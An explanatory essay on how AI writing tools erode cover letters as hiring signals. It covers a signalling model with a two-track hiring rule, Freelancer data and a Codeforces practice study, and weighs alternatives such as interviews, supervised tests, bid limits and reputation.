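Suppose a group of applicants have identical records, but half have a hidden quality of 1 and half have a hidden quality of 0. They all submit written work, and each can raise its score above their hidden quality until the effort outweighs the value of the job. The maximum increase varies between applicants, spread evenly over a range, and is unrelated to hidden quality. The employer sets a bar that half the applicants will clear.

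| Gap between the best and worst polishers | Good applicants who clear the bar | Others who clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 75% | 25% |
| 10 points | 55% | 45% |
| 100 points | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Hidden quality is worth one point in every row, while the value of polishing rises to as much as 100 points. The employer therefore learns less and less from the written work, until hiring on records alone would work about as well.

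Very high scores still carry some information. In the second row, suppose the maximums run from 1 to 11 points. Nobody with a hidden quality of 0 will score above 11, so only good applicants will clear a bar set just above 11. They will be the tenth of the good applicants who are best at polishing.

Qian and Yu use this idea to build a two-track hiring rule. The employer hires people with strong records without asking them to write anything. Some people whose records fall short can choose to submit written work, and they get the job if it meets a very high standard. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the standard for records. When the gap in polishing skill is large, this simple rule does almost as well as the best possible rule.

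The second track keeps only a small part of the benefit letters used to offer. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on records alone is worth 1.375 per applicant, and the second track adds about 0.01 divided by the gap in polishing skill, or 0.001 when the gap is 10. People who use it also put in effort worth nearly as much as the job to clear the bar. Society benefits only if they are better than the people they replace by enough to outweigh this effort. If polishing skill has no upper limit, no bar is high enough to keep everyone else out, and the gain is even smaller.

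It's unclear whether differences in polishing skill are growing. On Freelancer, the AI writing tool narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. But 47% of the workers who had it used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids, while 26% used it for more than nine-tenths, and the scores in Galdin and Silbert's data became more spread out. Differences probably grew while some people had adopted AI and others hadn't. If everyone ends up using equally good tools, the gap may close again, but employers will then receive letters that are all about as good as a letter can be.

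Qian and Yu also assume that among people with the same record, polishing skill is unrelated to hidden quality. If good applicants benefit more from AI, as experts from non-English-speaking countries did in Cowgill and colleagues' study, written work may stay useful for screening for longer.

### What employers can use instead

Past work is the obvious replacement for cover letters, and employers on Freelancer already rely on it more. But before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never had a job on the platform when they applied. A tailored proposal was one of the few ways they could show that they were worth hiring. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift to reputation may favour established workers over newcomers, and that the effect could be worse in markets without public reviews, such as those for first jobs or college places.

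Newcomers may also find it harder to get noticed. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. The platform ranks applications mostly by reputation and past performance, so employers who stop reading early will tend to miss newcomers.

When Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators in the hiring study what they would rather rely on, the most common choice was interviews. Evaluators were also willing to pay $2.10 to $2.40 more per pitch for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT. But interviews take the employer's time as well as the applicant's, so employers will offer them only to people who already look promising on paper. According to Qian and Yu's summary of a 2026 paper by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues, employers who give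 more weight to experience may reject inexperienced people who would have done well, and a fairly cheap test between the application and the interview can give those people another chance.

A test like this works only if applicants can't have AI take it for them. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision. Yao treated solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections as possible signs of AI use. Among users who reached neither of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise participants in person, those who showed more of these signs improved more slowly after ChatGPT came out. Among newer users who did reach one of the contests, those whose practice shifted more towards this pattern tended to have better team scores.

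Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them, while others use it to learn more, and the two groups' records look the same until they have to work without AI. The evidence is only correlational, and Yao couldn't see who used AI. Still, it suggests that polished practice records and portfolios may have the same weakness as cover letters, and that a supervised test could make up for it.

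Supervised tests shut out people who can't travel to them or take time off work, and applicants have a reason to cram when a job is at stake. The tests may also turn away people who do mediocre work alone but excellent work with AI, and they could be the better hires if the job allows AI.

Another option is to limit how many applications people can send. Freelancer gives free members 6 bids a month, and members who pay $8.95 can send 100. When bids are scarce, using one shows interest in a job, and writing tools don't change that. But it doesn't show ability, and a limit is hardest on people who need many attempts to get their first job. Workers with more money can also get around the limit more easily, since they can buy more bids.

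Employers may also fall back on guesses about groups. Cowgill and colleagues point to American laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. In 2018, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr reported that the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants grew after such laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City. Without that information, employers seem to have assumed that Black applicants were more likely to have a record, and Black applicants without one had lost the chance to show it.
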